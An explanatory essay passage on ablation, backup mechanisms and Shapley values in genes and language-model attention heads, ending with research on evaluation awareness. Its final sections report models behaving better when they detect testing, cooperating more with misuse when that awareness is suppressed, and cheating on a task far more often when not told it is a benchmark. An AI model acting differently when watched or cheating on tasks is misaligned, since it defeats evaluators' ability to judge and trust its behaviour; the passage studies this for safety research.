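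In pasta wheat, either of the two PHS1 genes, at its usual level of activity, is enough for normal starch granules. This differs from what philosophers call preemption, as when Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's breaks it before Billy's arrives. Mueller classes GPT-2's backup heads as preemption. The Emilins in zebrafish are similar. They protect the blood vessels of egfl7 mutants only because their levels rise after the mutation.

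A null result supports only the claim that the outcome does not depend on a part while everything else is in place. To check by brute force that one of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads doesn't matter whatever else is missing, a researcher would have to remove it along with every possible set of the other 143, or about 10⁴³ sets.

Preemption is the easier problem, because researchers can remove the cause they have found and see what takes over. When two causes act simultaneously, researchers have no first cause to start from. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated exactly this in a large language model. Effects in neural networks usually add up, so removing one part changes the output slightly even if the answer stays the same. In the picture experiment, for example, ablating single heads still moved the margin between the two answers by 0.2 to 1.7 points. Measuring margins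 as well as answers will catch many of these cases, but not those where the effect has levelled off completely.

Mueller also recommends activating inactive parts, in addition to disabling active ones. If either A or B is enough to produce an outcome, removing A from the intact system doesn't change the outcome, but restoring A when both are missing brings it back. Geneticists used the same logic when they gave a working FAM50B gene to cells that lacked it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports that searches based only on disrupting a working model cannot fully recover such either-or arrangements. Adding the reverse test, which restores parts of a disrupted model, gave more complete circuits that varied less between repeated searches.

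### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Another approach is to give each part a share of the credit. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, does this by imagining that the parts join an empty system one at a time. A part's value is the average amount by which its arrival raises the score, over every possible order. For two parts, A's value is

½ × [score(A) − score(neither)] + ½ × [score(A and B) − score(B)]

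If either part alone is enough for a score of 10, whichever arrives first adds 10 and the other adds nothing, so each has a value of 5. For the four arrangements in the toy example near the start, the values are:

| Arrangement | Cost of removing A | Cost of removing B | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| The score needs both | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
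| Each adds 5 independently | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A does all the work | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Shapley values improve on single ablations by distinguishing a backup from a useless part. B's value is 5 in the first row, where it is a backup, and 0 in the last, where it is useless. But Shapley values measure how much of the score to credit to a part and don't show whether the system can lose it. The first three rows have identical values, although one can safely remove either part in the first row and neither part in the second.

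The same arithmetic applies to genes if the score is, for example, how fast cells grow. It requires data on cells that lack both genes, which exist for only a small fraction of pairs, and it can't be done for most pairs of genes in people. It also averages over systems with many parts missing, which may have little relevance to a person who lacks one gene or a model that lacks one head.

When a system has many parts, researchers need shortcuts to estimate Shapley values. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) proposes pruning the attention heads with the lowest approximate Shapley values, calculated from single heads and pairs only. This approximation can fail badly if three parts are interchangeable. If each part scores 10 alone, each pair also scores 10 instead of 20, which gives a correction of −10 per pair. Half of that correction goes to each member, and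 each part belongs to two pairs, so its approximate value is 10 − 5 − 5 = 0, while its full Shapley value is 3.3. Pruning every part with an approximate value of 0 would remove all three and lose the whole score.

The paper also calculates its scores from how varied the heads' attention patterns are, without ablating anything. A low score might identify a head with a predictable pattern, but removing that head could still do harm.

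### Deleting a part and ruling out reliance on it

An engineer who wants to delete a part needs to know that the system will perform well enough without it in the conditions it will meet. It helps if a backup takes over, as long as the engineer keeps the backup. Similarly, the finding that human knockouts help predict which drugs get past early safety trials is useful whatever the reason those people are healthy.

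Saying that a behaviour does not rely on a part is a stronger claim than saying that the behaviour survives the part's removal. A backup can make the stronger claim wrong, because the intact system may use the part all the time and switch to the backup only when the part is removed. This matters in safety testing, where developers want to know whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised that someone is testing it.

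*Tim Hua's Shortform* summarises an experiment from Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's capabilities and safety. Anthropic's researchers found that patterns of internal activity related to testing became stronger in the later stages of training. They then suppressed these patterns by steering, which means altering the model's internal activity. The model remarked less often that it was being tested, and it sometimes gave more misaligned responses, meaning responses at odds with how its developers want it to behave. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* puts the rate of misaligned behaviour at 0% before the suppression and 8% after it.

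This is a positive result, so backups are not the main worry. It suggests that some of the good behaviour depended on the model recognising that it was being tested. But steering may instead have disturbed something else, much as a morpholino might poison an embryo. Researchers can check for this by steering with unrelated patterns of the same strength.

If suppression changed nothing, the result would be harder to interpret, for the same four reasons as any other null result. For example, the model might represent the same information elsewhere, or the test might not give it an opportunity to misbehave. *Evaluation Awareness* summarises Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Suppressing several related patterns made that model more willing to cooperate with misuse, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. The limited effects are weak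 evidence that those behaviours do not depend on awareness of testing.

Researchers can test whether suppression works by trying it where the right answer is known. Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add a particular kind of annotation to its code more often when it appeared to be under evaluation. Steering made the model behave under evaluation as it would in ordinary use. The researchers had derived the steering pattern from the model before this training, so they had not tailored it to the trained behaviour. This shows that the method can work, although awareness that develops in ordinary training might be harder to suppress than a habit that researchers deliberately taught.

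Detecting a model's awareness of being tested is not enough to measure how that awareness affects its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the report on Claude Mythos 5.2. A review of the model's internal activity linked awareness of testing to a specific choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts from one set of behavioural tests, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

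Researchers can also strengthen the suspected cause instead of suppressing it, as Mueller recommends for ablation studies. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes adding one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of attempts instead of 34%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task, but it is direct evidence that telling Fable 5.2 about a test can change what it does. If suppressing awareness in that model showed no effect, researchers would need to reconcile that with this result.
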